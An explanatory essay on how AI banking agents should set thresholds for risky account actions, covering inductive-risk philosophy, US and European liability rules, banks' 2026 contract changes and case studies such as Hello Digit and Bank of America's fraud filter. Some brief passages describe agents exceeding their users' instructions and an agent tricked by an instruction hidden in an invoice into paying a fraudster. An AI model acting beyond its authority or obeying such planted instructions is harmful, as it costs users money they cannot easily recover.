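Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgments as part of their scientific work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

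*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) developed the argument using animal studies of dioxin, a pollutant that may cause cancer. A stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers, a laxer standard does the reverse, and only a better test reduces both. In a later passage quoted in *Gatekeeping* (2026), Douglas observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Similarly, an account agent needs to require strong evidence before transferring savings but act on weaker evidence when an insurance policy is about to lapse.

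The best-known reply is that the forecaster should report a probability and leave the decision to others. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The evidence might be good enough to vaccinate a pet monkey but not a child. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will make the wrong choice for either the vet or the doctor. If the scientist gives both the probability, each can decide based on how bad a mistake would be.

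Software makes this division of labor easy. One component can forecast that the account is 97% likely to be able to spare $100, and another can compare that figure with the user's threshold. Given the same forecast, the software makes the transfer for a user who values each successful transfer at $2, and so has a threshold of 94.6%, but not for a user who cares only about the interest.

But values can also affect the forecast. Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply and argued that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey answered that a scientist shouldn't accept that hypothesis either, which leaves it unclear what the scientist should report. Douglas argues, more practically, that researchers choose methods and classify doubtful data before they report anything. Each choice makes one kind of error more likely, so the people who use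 the result can't weigh those errors for themselves.

Whoever classifies doubtful bank records can also decide, probably without realizing it, whether an agent should act. Suppose a provider has data on 10,000 past transfers, of which 80 clearly caused an overdraft and another 40 may have done so. If the provider counts the 40 doubtful cases as harmless, the success rate is 99.2%, and if it counts them as failures, the rate is 98.8%. With a user threshold of 99.1%, the agent should act under the first classification but not the second.

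This doesn't defeat Jeffrey's proposal, because the provider can report both figures and let the people affected choose, although somebody still has to decide which doubts are worth mentioning. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument has weaknesses, but maintains that advisers can't avoid value judgments when they communicate their results. *Inductive Risk* argues, against critics who would confine the problem to policy advice, that scientific conclusions always carry some risk of error and that concern for truth alone can't determine how to manage it.

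Separating the forecast from the threshold is still a good idea, because it puts the largest value judgment where the user can see and change it. The user also has to understand what the forecast's probability refers to. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026), a paper on medical AI, recommends testing whether users can tell the probability of a condition from the risk of a bad outcome. "97% likely to stay above $100" and "97% likely to avoid a fee" are different forecasts, and an agent could easily present one as the other.

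### Whose losses belong in the sum

Perhaps the most natural rule is to add up the losses of everyone the action affects, counting each dollar equally, as economists often do. Shavell (2002) minimizes the total cost of accidents and precautions, whoever pays, on the grounds that taxes and transfers can correct an unfair distribution afterwards.

If an agent counts everyone's gains and losses equally, an overdraft fee counts for less than its full amount, because part of it is profit for the bank. Suppose $5 of the $35 fee covers real costs, such as staff time. The other $30 is a loss to the user and an equal gain to the bank, so the cost of a wrong transfer falls to $5 and the threshold falls from 99.1% to 93.8%. The agent would then accept almost seven times as many overdrafts as its user would.

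The interest can cancel too. If one bank holds both accounts, the user's $0.33 in interest is a cost to that bank. Unless moving the money benefits someone else, the transfer gains nothing for the group, and by this reasoning the agent should never make it. Few people would want a savings agent that reasoned like this. The appeal to taxes doesn't help much, since no tax compensates people for overdrafts that an agent caused. Shavell allows that if society doesn't use taxes to redistribute in this way, a legal rule's effect on distribution could be a reason to choose it over another.

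A different rule, from agency law, is to count only the user's costs, because the agent acts for the user. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes loyalty as maximizing the benefit to the person the agent works for, except where that would break the law. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) explains that the law imposes such duties on doctors, for example, because they could take advantage of knowing things their patients don't. A provider that can see the agent's threshold when the user can't is in a similar position. A loyal agent counts the $35 in full and ignores the bank's profit and the provider's commission.

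An agent that considers only its user's interests can harm other people. Suppose it notices a $40 card payment that might be fraudulent. If it disputes the payment and the payment was fraudulent, the user gets $40 back. If the payment was genuine, the merchant loses the $40 and pays a $20 fee, while the user loses nothing. A purely loyal agent would dispute every payment it had the slightest doubt about, which isn't illegal as long as the disputes are honest. If the agent instead weighs the merchant's $60 loss from a wrong dispute against the user's $40 loss from a missed one, it needs to be at least 60% sure the payment is fraudulent before disputing it.

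The two examples support a rule that the agent should count the user's losses in full, add any losses it would impose on outsiders, and ignore what others gain from the user's mistakes. It would then leave out the bank's $30 profit when deciding whether to risk an overdraft, but include the merchant's $60 loss when deciding whether to dispute a payment. This rule is a moral choice, and an economist who cares only about the total of everyone's gains and losses would reject it. It still gives an account agent reasonable thresholds in both cases.

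It may be better still to let users decide how much risk to take. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) considers whether an agent should copy its user's attitude to risk or follow one chosen by its developer. The answer depends largely on why the user dislikes risk. A financial adviser might gamble a cautious client's retirement savings and win. If the client was cautious only to make sure of having enough money, the gamble did no harm. But if the client objects to anyone gambling with the money, the adviser has harmed them even though they are richer. An agent that ignores such a client's attitude to risk does harm even when every transfer succeeds.

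It is hard in practice to find out what users want. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that people's choices between hypothetical lotteries are a poor guide, because the answers change with the size of the sums and the wording of the question. Broad questions about willingness to take risks produce more reliable but less precise answers. People may also judge a single decision differently from a long series of them. Many would refuse a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750, but would accept a hundred such flips. Someone who sets a threshold by imagining a single overdraft may therefore set it too high for an agent that will make hundreds of small transfers.

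Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a range of designs between full deference to the user and one fixed setting for everyone. A developer can let users choose but rule out reckless settings, or offer a short menu, as pension providers do with cautious and adventurous funds. For a savings agent, each setting could show the expected interest and number of overdrafts a year. The user could accept more risk to their own money, but not more risk to the merchant's money.

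Giving the user a veto over each action can shift blame to the user without protecting them any better. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that developers may be tempted to ask for approval at the last second to avoid legal liability. They argue that approval counts as a real endorsement only if the user has the relevant details and enough attention to consider them. By that standard, a user who approves a $100 transfer hasn't endorsed it if the request didn't mention a possible fee.

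### The same $35 for different users

A $35 fee takes 35% of the money of someone with $100 and 0.35% of the money of someone with $10,000. Economists often assume that a given percentage change matters equally at any level of wealth. On that assumption, the fee hurts the poorer user about 120 times as much.

The loss matters more to the poorer user, but this barely changes the threshold because the $0.33 of interest also matters about 100 times as much to them. If each user could gain $0.33 or lose $35, the threshold would be 99.2% for the user with $100 and 99.1% for the user with $10,000. The thresholds would differ much more for larger losses, as they do for any risk-averse user.

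The weights matter much more when a provider adds up results across users. Suppose a lower threshold would bring $0.33 to each of 1,000 users who have $10,000 and a $35 fee to each of nine users who have $100. The total gain would be $330 and the total loss $315, but weighted by what the money means to each person, the losses are more than a hundred times the gains. A provider that sets its threshold to maximize total dollars could make this trade without noticing.

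Poorer users also tend to lose more dollars when a transfer fails, because they have less money to stop one shortage from leading to another. If a failed transfer causes three $35 fees and a $50 late charge, the loss is $155 and the threshold rises to 99.8%. At a forecast of 99.5%, the agent should make the transfer for a user who would lose only $35 but not for one who would lose $155, so a single threshold will be wrong for one of them.

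If a provider has to use one threshold anyway, it matters which users it suits badly. The philosopher Lara Buchak holds that someone deciding for a group should follow the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this gives too little weight to the gains that people miss. For the savings transfer, Buchak's principle works better. With a threshold of 99.8%, the user who stands to lose $35 misses at most about $0.25 per decision, while a threshold of 99.1% can cost the user who stands to lose $155 about $1.12. With a bill, protecting the poorest users may require a lower threshold, because a missed payment could leave them without electricity.

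Jeffrey rejected applying the strictest standard to everyone because it gives the wrong answer for people who don't need it. A single standard is harder to justify for a bank account agent than for a vaccine manufacturer, because the agent makes a separate decision for each user and already has access to the balance, the fee and the bills that are due.

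## Who pays for an agent's mistake under current law and contracts

In practice, laws and contracts determine the provider's cost share, which has so far been treated as a variable between 0% and 100%. In the United States, the bank usually bears most of the loss when a stranger steals from a consumer's account, and the customer bears it when someone they let into the account makes a mistake. Customers give their AI agents access, so they probably bear the losses from most agents' mistakes. The provider pays what it has promised, plus whatever customers win from it in disputes.

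### Regulation E and stolen money

The main protection for bank accounts is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, together with Regulation E, the federal rules that implement it. They limit how much a customer can lose to an unauthorized transfer. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. The $100 savings transfer doesn't qualify, because the user gave the agent authority to move spare money into savings and still owns the $100. Regulation E therefore doesn't protect the user from the $35 fee.

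When someone does steal from the account, the customer's share depends on how quickly they report it. The limits in the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* are as follows:

| When the customer reports | Most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that a card or login was lost or stolen | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorized transfer | No limit on transfers made after the 60 days, if the bank shows that a timely report would have prevented them |

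In an example from the CFPB's official comments, a thief steals a card on Monday. The customer notices that day but doesn't tell the bank until Friday. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. The customer would lose $50 of the first transfer and all of the second, a total of $650, but liability is limited to $500. If the thief had taken the $600 on Tuesday and the $100 on Thursday, the customer would lose only $150.

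The 60-day limit is a particular danger for people who leave their accounts to an agent, because they are less likely to read their statements. The 60 days start when the bank sends the statement, whether or not anyone reads it, while the two-day period starts when the customer learns of the theft.

Before the bank can charge the customer anything, it must also have told them about these limits, how to report a problem, and which days count as business days, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. If they disagree about whether the customer authorized a transfer, the bank must prove that the customer did.

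A customer normally has 60 days from the statement to report an error. The bank then has ten business days to investigate, or usually up to 45 days if it credits the disputed money to the account in the meantime. It must report the result within three business days of finishing and tell the customer that they can request the documents it used, as Consumer Compliance Outlook (2021) explains. If the bank finds an error, it must also refund any fees it charged as a result. The customer should therefore get back a $35 overdraft fee caused by a theft, but will have to pay one caused by the agent's own bad forecast.

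This applies only to accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. A shop owner whose agent overpays a supplier from a business account must rely on the contract with the bank and on state law.

### Access that the customer handed over

One exception in Regulation E matters more for agents than any of the regulation's liability limits. A customer who gives someone the means to use an account is "fully liable" if that person does more than the customer allowed, until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. The official comments mention a family member or a co-worker. If a customer lends a brother a debit card to withdraw $50 and he withdraws $500, the customer bears the whole loss.

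It isn't obvious that this exception covers software, because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, and an AI agent is neither. A bank could answer that the customer gave access to the agent's provider, which is an organization, or that the agent is only a tool, like a web browser, so the customer started the transfer. The customer loses on either argument. Replying that the exception doesn't apply because software is not a person would also undermine the customer's claim, since an unauthorized transfer has to be started by a person other than the customer.

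*Agentic AI Payments* (2026), from the Consumer Bankers Association, a bank trade group, concludes that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes, which could be costly. The paper grew out of a two-day meeting of banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer groups. It treats the law as unsettled, including whether connecting an agent counts as giving someone the means of access.

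If a thief steals the login from the provider and empties the account, the transfer looks unauthorized because the customer never gave the thief access, so the usual limits should apply. The outcome is less clear if a fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice and the agent follows it. The fraudster never has the login, and the agent makes the payment using access the customer gave it. A court could decide that the agent exceeded its authority, in which case the customer pays, or that the fraudster started the transfer, in which case the bank probably does.

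A customer who no longer trusts an agent should tell the bank as well as the provider, because only notice to the bank ends the exception. The customer can give notice in person, by phone or in writing, and a letter counts once they post it.

Customers may not be liable for mistakes made by a bank's own agent. Under the official comments to Regulation E, they owe nothing for mistaken transfers started by a bank's employee. An AI model isn't an employee, but a customer could argue that a transfer the bank's software chose to make was the bank's own. The argument might not help with transfers to savings, because the regulation exempts most automatic transfers between a customer's accounts at the same bank under a standing agreement.

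### Credit cards and other ways to pay

Credit cards fall under a different rule, Regulation Z, which limits the customer's loss from unauthorized use to $50 even if they report it late. The limit doesn't apply if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Someone has apparent authority when the cardholder's behavior gives others good reason to think that person may use the card. Entering a card number into a shopping agent could easily count. The Consumer Bankers Association says it is "at best, unclear" how the rule applies to agents. It cites a Connecticut case in which a cardholder received $25 a month for adding someone as a secondary user of his account. The court held that he couldn't claim unauthorized use because he had benefited from the arrangement.

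Credit cards give customers more help in disputes with sellers than bank transfers do. A cardholder can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived and withhold the disputed amount during the investigation. Regulation E has no equivalent for bank transfers. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard add other protections, including chargebacks, which take the money back from the seller, and zero liability for unauthorized payments. None of these helps much if the agent buys the wrong jacket from an honest shop. The sale is probably binding, since most states have adopted a law under which software can form a contract without anyone reviewing it.

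The Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents looking for low prices will move payments to cheaper systems without these protections, such as stablecoins. Suppose a seller offers $2 off a $100 purchase for paying in stablecoins, and there is a 3% chance that the goods never arrive. If a credit card would recover the whole $100 and a stablecoin payment would recover nothing, the user gives up protection worth an expected $3 to save $2. An agent that chooses the payment method by price alone can therefore raise the cost of its own mistakes.

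In the UK, a customer normally loses at most £35 if a thief uses their card or login, unless the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent. The bank has to refund the rest by the end of the next business day. The EU's limit is €50. In both places, if a company licensed to start payments from customers' bank accounts makes an unauthorized payment, the customer's bank refunds the customer first and then recovers the money from the company if it was responsible. An agent provider with this license would have to answer to a bank, which is better placed to pursue it than a customer with a small loss. But these refunds don't cover a payment that the customer authorized and the agent timed badly.

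### The new terms of autumn 2026

American banks began restricting outside agents in October 2026, after finding that some had entered customers' accounts or tried to make payments against the banks' policies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*. In *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, Beliūnas (2026) names JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley among the banks blocking these agents.

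Several banks also rewrote their contracts in November. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Wikitree, reported that Citi's new terms treat everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act and make the customer responsible even if someone hacks the agent. It also lists PNC and Citizens among the banks that had tightened their terms. Wells Fargo followed on November 24.

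The version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) that took effect in May already made customers responsible for transactions by people they had authorized, "including those you did not want or intend". But it defined an authorized representative as a "person with authority", which left some doubt about whether the term covered AI agents. The November version has a separate section on AI agents, under which their instructions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). The section also covers business accounts and makes customers solely responsible for monitoring their agents.

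Wells Fargo's summary for customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), is milder. It states that requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you", so a customer who read only the summary might think the bank would review each case. The summary also makes customers responsible for how anyone else they let into the account uses Wells Fargo's own AI tools.

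### Whether the terms are enforceable

The new terms may change little for many agent errors. If an agent sends $800 when the user asked for $80, Regulation E probably already leaves the loss with the user, because the user gave the agent access. Under the new terms, the bank doesn't have to argue about whether software counts as a person.

A term that makes customers pay for losses from hacking is much more open to challenge. If a thief gets into an agent and steals $2,000, and the customer reports it the next day, Regulation E should limit the customer's loss to $50, while a term like Citi's would make the customer bear all of it. Regulation E lets a contract reduce the customer's liability below the legal limits but not raise it, and the 1978 law bars contracts that waive the rights it gives customers. Carelessness doesn't raise the limits either, so a customer who writes a PIN on the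 back of a card is still protected.

The bank's best argument is that there is nothing to waive, because the transfer came through an agent the customer had given access to the account and so was never unauthorized. That argument fits an agent that misread an instruction, but it fits badly when a stranger has taken over the agent, because a customer who gives a piece of software access hasn't agreed to give it to whoever breaks into that software. A court would probably side with the customer in a takeover, but no court has yet decided the question.

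It may be a long time before a court decides who pays for an agent's mistake. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect these disputes to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. But Wells Fargo's May agreement sends most disputes to a private arbitrator, whose decision is binding, and bars customers from joining together in a class action. Arbitrators' decisions usually don't bind anyone outside the case. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 does help people with small claims, since a customer who wins can recover legal fees and, in an individual case, $100 to $1,000 on top of the loss.

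An unenforceable term can still save a bank money. Wells Fargo tells customers in its agreement, in capitals, that they use agents "AT YOUR OWN RISK". Some customers who read that after a theft will assume they have no claim and so won't file one.

### What the banks and their critics say

Banks struggle to tell agents from customers. An agent that logs in with the customer's password looks much like the customer, and many banks check identity only at login. Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, said on a panel covered in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* that checking only at login holds banks back, as do limits on sharing signs of fraud with one another. Even a bank that recognizes an agent can't see what the customer authorized. If it had to refund every payment a customer later said the agent had got wrong,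 it would be insuring software it didn't choose and can't inspect, and some customers would make false claims.

That is a good reason for the bank not to pay for an agent's bad forecasts, but it doesn't follow that the customer should. The critics argue that the terms move losses to the party least able to prevent them. A customer can't test an agent's forecasts, see its threshold or secure the provider's servers. The provider can do all three, but a contract between the bank and its customer doesn't require the provider to pay anything. When someone hacks the agent, the bank can also take precautions that the customer can't, such as holding a $2,000 payment to a new recipient until the customer confirms it.

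Banks can fairly point out that customers can easily avoid the loss by not using an agent, or by letting it view the account but not move money. Customers who do this also give up the benefits of having an agent act for them.

Banks also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. They profit from idle deposits, which an agent could move to a better account every night. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* names deposits and credit cards as the two revenue sources most exposed to agents, because both rely heavily on customers not bothering to switch. Colliander (2026) noted in *Bankerna*, written for the Swedish business site Realtid, that banks are building their own AI assistants while tightening the terms for outside ones.

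None of this proves that the banks' safety concerns are a pretext, since a bank worried about fraud and a bank worried about losing deposits would both block agents today. The two should behave differently once agents can identify themselves and show exactly what the customer authorized, because the bank worried about fraud would then have much less reason to refuse them. According to Beliūnas, some of the banks that block agents are helping to design official access for Meta's agents, which suggests that they don't object to every outside agent.

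### Regulators

Regulators are examining whether the banks' liability policies for agents are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (December 7, 2026). Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The dispute would probably depend on whether customers can reasonably avoid the harm. A bank would argue that they can, by not connecting an agent. A regulator might accept that argument when an agent misreads an instruction, but not when someone breaks into the provider's systems.

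The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also has a new framework for examining how banks use AI. PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026) describes a legal analysis that treats the framework as a way for banks to check whether their existing controls work, starting with better documentation. Such records could matter in a dispute because the bank has to prove that the customer authorized a transfer. But the framework can't change the limits in Regulation E, which the CFPB is mainly responsible for enforcing at banks of this size.

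Providers face similar rules against unfair and deceptive practices. People at the Consumer Bankers Association's meeting suggested that a provider might be acting deceptively if it presented its agent as working for the customer while hiding that the agent served someone else. The shopping agent with a 20% commission could be an example if its provider kept the commission secret.

### What the provider owes

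Since the user usually can't recover the loss from the bank, the remaining option is to claim against the company that runs the agent, but its contract is unlikely to help. Software companies commonly supply their products "as is", exclude indirect losses and limit damages to a few months of fees. If a user pays $20 a month and the contract limits damages to six months of fees, the most they can recover is $120. That would cover one overdraft fee but not the $3,000 loss from missed rent. The company could also argue that the overdraft fee is an indirect loss, because the bank charged it and the transfer itself lost no money.

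Participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's meeting doubted that users could negotiate better terms, since few read these contracts and hardly any can change them. A user could instead sue for negligence or a defective product, but the participants were skeptical about that too, given the legal fees and the arbitration clauses that most online services use. Unless it has promised refunds, a provider therefore probably bears almost none of the cost of a single overdraft, which lowers the action threshold that suits it.

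A provider's promise to refund overdrafts, if kept, would be worth more to the user than most of these legal rights. It would cover overdrafts caused by a bad forecast, which Regulation E does not, and the user wouldn't have to prove negligence.

The table shows who probably pays for each kind of error on a US consumer's bank account, assuming an outside company runs the agent and has not promised refunds.

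| Error | Who probably pays | What no court has decided |
|---|---|---|
| **Misread instruction:** the agent sends $800 instead of $80 | The user, unless the recipient returns the extra $720 | Whether giving access to software counts as giving it to a "person" |
| **Bad forecast:** a savings transfer leads to a $35 overdraft fee | The user | Whether a provider is negligent if its agent acts on too weak a forecast |
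| **Stolen login:** a thief takes $2,000 through a hacked agent | The bank, except for $50 if the user reports it within two business days | Whether the banks' new terms can make the user pay the rest |
| **Tricked agent:** a false invoice persuades the agent to pay $400 | Unclear, but the bank will probably refuse and leave the loss with the user | Whether the fraudster or the agent started the payment |

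## What automated account actions have cost people

Several companies have used software that moved or froze people's money based on wrong guesses, and official records document many of the losses and who bore them. Most of the programs were simpler than an AI agent, but they made similar decisions. Regulators step in only when something has gone wrong, so their cases don't show how often automation works well.

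### Hello Digit's savings transfers

Like the agent in the running example, Hello Digit automatically moved money out of customers' checking accounts. Customers gave the company access to those accounts and paid it $5 a month. Its algorithm forecast how much each customer could spare and when, then moved that amount to an account that Hello Digit held in its own name for the customers' benefit. According to the CFPB, the company said the tool "never transfers more than you can afford" and gave a "no overdraft guarantee".

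Hello Digit's automated transfers routinely caused overdrafts. The company received complaints about them every day, and nearly 70,000 refund requests between 2017 and the CFPB's August 2022 order. Goodman and Tilley (2022), in *CFPB Announces $2.7 Million Fine Against Consumer Budget-Management Fintech Company*, report the CFPB's allegations that the service caused overdrafts for 1–2% of users and that the company knew its algorithm sometimes relied on stale or inaccurate data. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the CFPB found that Hello Digit had known since its inception that the algorithm couldn't precisely predict the right amount to transfer. The company settled without admitting or denying any of this.

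Customers' banks charged them the fees, which Hello Digit had promised to refund but often refused to. According to the CFPB's *Hello Digit, LLC*, the order required the company to pay at least $68,145 to customers whose refund requests it had denied, plus a $2.7 million penalty.

The $68,145 refund is surprisingly small. At $35 a fee, it would cover about 1,950 overdrafts, less than 3% of the requests. Perhaps Hello Digit paid most of the requests, or perhaps its transfers hadn't caused many of the overdrafts it refused to cover. If it did pay most requests, it bore much of the cost of its own mistakes, and its transfers still kept overdrawing accounts.

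One possible reason is that Hello Digit also gained from the transfers. From as early as mid-2017, it kept a significant amount of the interest on customers' savings while telling them it kept none. Keeping interest lowers a provider's threshold for transferring money, but the CFPB didn't allege in its announcement that this influenced how Hello Digit set its transfers.

The penalty was about 40 times the refunds and came to about $39 for each of the 70,000 requests, a little more than a typical overdraft fee. But the CFPB imposed it for deceiving customers with false statements about overdrafts, refunds and interest. It did not find that the company had set its threshold too low. Another company could have made the same transfers without committing any of these violations if it had warned customers that one or two in a hundred would overdraw and refunded every fee.

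An error rate also can't be calculated, because neither the CFPB's announcement nor its summary of the order gives the number of transfers. With the costs in the running example, a transfer is worth making only if its chance of failure is below about 0.9%. If Hello Digit made fewer than about 7.5 million transfers in those five years, more than 0.9% of them led to a refund request, but if it made 70 million, only 0.1% did. The 1–2% figure doesn't give the error rate either, because it counts users, not transfers. Suppose 1.5% of users had one overdraft each. The failure rate would be 1.5% if each user had one transfer and 0.03% if each had fifty. Even a low average could include some reckless transfers among thousands of safe ones.

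### Bank of America's fraud filter

Software can also hurt people by keeping them from their own money. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Bank of America delivered unemployment benefits for 12 states on prepaid debit cards. Thieves stole money from many eligible cardholders, who then asked the bank for refunds. Other criminals obtained benefits themselves and reported thefts that had never happened, according to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*. In a court filing quoted in American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*, the bank called the fraud "perhaps the largest epidemic of consumer financial fraud in U.S. history."

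The bank therefore had to judge whether each report of a theft was genuine. Until late September 2020, it could compare the customer's address with the location of the withdrawal, look at footage from the cash machine, or contact the customer. It then switched to an automated filter with three indicators. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), the bank rejected any report that met at least one indicator without further investigation and, for most of the next six months, also froze the customer's account. A customer with a frozen account couldn't spend the benefits already in it or receive new ones.

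The bank used the same flag to reject claims and to freeze accounts, two actions with very different costs. Rejecting an honest customer's claim leaves them without the stolen money. Freezing the account also cuts them off from their remaining balance and next week's benefits, so it should require stronger evidence.

In about eight months, the bank used the filter to reject roughly 188,000 reports from customers who were wrongly refused, as the order defines it. It also ran the filter on old California claims and took back the money on more than 11,000 that it had already investigated and paid. Customers with frozen accounts went weeks or months without their benefits. Some missed phone and utility payments, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession.

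Much of this harm arose because mistakes were hard to undo. Californians generally had to prove their identity to the state's employment department before the bank would unfreeze their accounts. In August 2020, the month before the bank introduced the filter, the department answered and resolved 1% of its incoming calls. In March 2021 the bank began blocking cards instead of freezing accounts, and customers could lift a block by proving their identity to the bank. The filter was no more accurate, but each mistake now did less harm to an honest customer.

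The bank bore the loss when it missed a fraud, but customers bore most of the loss when it wrongly froze an account. Suppose, for illustration, that a customer reports a $1,000 theft. If the bank pays a false claim, it loses $1,000. If it rejects a true claim and freezes the account, the customer loses the $1,000 and another $500 in late fees and trouble. If the bank counts both losses in full, it should reject the claim and freeze the account only when it is at least 60% sure the claim is false. If it expects to bear only a tenth of the customer's loss, its own threshold falls to 150/1,150, or about 13%. The bank's staff knew that the filter could not replace an investigation. An internal presentation from September 2020 stated that finding fraud would take a "detailed review of specific accounts", which the volume of claims made "unmanageable".

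The CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the OCC (2022) fined it another $125 million. The bank also had to compensate customers for the stolen money and for the time their accounts were frozen, and to let them claim more if they could show greater losses. The CFPB expected this compensation to reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

Bank of America may still have to pay more over the freezes. Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial* (2026) reports that Judge Gonzalo Curiel sent claims by more than 100,000 Californians to trial in August 2026. They are seeking triple and punitive damages, which could make the bank pay more than its customers lost. Altshuler Berzon, one of the law firms representing the customers, quotes the judge in *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* as finding a genuine dispute over whether the bank "acted with malice or oppression".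 The ruling came long after the freezes, too late to help anyone who had already lost a home or a car.

Unlike in the Hello Digit case, the CFPB objected here to how the bank made its decisions. It found that rejecting claims and freezing accounts based on the filter alone was unfair, and it banned both practices. A federal court's injunction in *Yick v. Bank of America* (2021) had already barred the bank from considering the filter's results when investigating Californians' claims. Neither the ban nor the injunction required the bank to raise the filter's threshold.

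The order doesn't give how many reports the filter flagged, so its error rate is also unknown. If it flagged 200,000, nearly all of its rejections were wrong, but if it flagged a million, about four in five were right, which would pass the 60% threshold above. Even then, the bank would have broken the law, because Regulation E requires a reasonable investigation however accurate the filter is.

### Lenders that keep trying

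Online payday lenders make small, expensive loans, usually due on the borrower's next payday, and collect by debiting the borrower's checking account without being certain that it holds enough money. If the balance is too low, the bank either covers the payment as an overdraft or refuses it. In 2012, banks typically charged the borrower $34 in either case. The CFPB's *Online Payday Loan Payments* (2016) followed 19,685 accounts with debits from 332 lenders over 18 months in 2011 and 2012.

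| Attempt | Account covers the payment | Bank covers it as an overdraft | Bank refuses it | What the lender can expect to collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 88% | 6% | 6% | $152 |
| 2nd | 21% | 10% | 70% | $53 |
| 3rd | 20% | 8% | 73% | $46 |
| 4th | 10% | 7% | 83% | $32 |
| 5th | 11% | 5% | 85% | $21 |

A refused payment is strong evidence that the next attempt will fail too. Lenders still tried again after three-quarters of first refusals, usually within a week.

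The lender's threshold for a second attempt to collect a payment is far lower than the borrower's. A successful second attempt brought in $176 on average, so if a refusal costs the lender $0.50, it gains by trying whenever the chance of success is above about 0.3%. If success saves the borrower a $25 late charge and a refusal costs $34, the borrower's threshold is 34/59, or about 58%. Only 30% of second attempts succeeded, and about a third of the successful ones overdrew the account.

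Later attempts cost the borrower even more relative to what the lender collected. The CFPB found that 13% of the payments that failed or caused an overdraft carried no bank fee. If that share was the same for every attempt, a second attempt would, on average, cost the borrower about $24 in fees and collect $53 for the lender. A fifth attempt would cost about $27 and collect only $21.

Some lenders also split a payment, for example by sending three requests for $100 when $300 was due, as the CFPB (2016) explained when it announced the study. They hope the account will cover at least one of them. When a lender sent several requests on the same day, whether or not it was splitting a payment, they nearly always all succeeded or all failed. Only 3% of these requests were on days with mixed results. Splitting a risky payment into three would probably do little to make an agent's action safer, and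 it could triple the fees.

Half of the accounts had at least one payment that failed or caused an overdraft. Their owners paid the banks an average of $185 in fees on these debits, and the worst-hit tenth paid at least $432. Those figures exclude any lender charges. By the end of the study, banks had closed 36% of the accounts with a refused payment, compared with 3% of all accounts in the sample. The debits may not have caused all those closures, since some of the accounts were probably in trouble already.

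The CFPB couldn't always tell a second attempt from the next scheduled payment, because its data included debits but not loan agreements. The fees are also out of date, because the largest banks no longer charge for refusing a payment. A failed attempt now costs their customers less, though an overdraft can still be expensive.

A federal rule now limits these attempts by requiring a covered lender to get the borrower's permission to try again after two failures in a row, according to the CFPB's *New protections for payday and installment loans take effect March 30*. Two days before the rule took effect in 2025, the CFPB announced that it would not prioritize enforcement and might narrow the rule, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB will not enforce small-dollar rule* (2025). An agent that pays bills could follow the rule even if its probability estimates were poor, because the rule doesn't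 require a forecast.

### AI agents

The evidence about language-model agents is much thinner. Mills (2026), in *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts*, reported for Axios in October that big American banks had found outside agents in customers' accounts, some of which had tried to do things that appeared to go beyond their users' instructions. The report relies on unnamed sources and doesn't describe a specific payment or give any customer's loss. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not seen "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

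Some of these agents may also have been following instructions that the banks couldn't see. The report is good evidence that banks are worried and helps explain their later restrictions on agents, but it is weak evidence of how often agents make mistakes.

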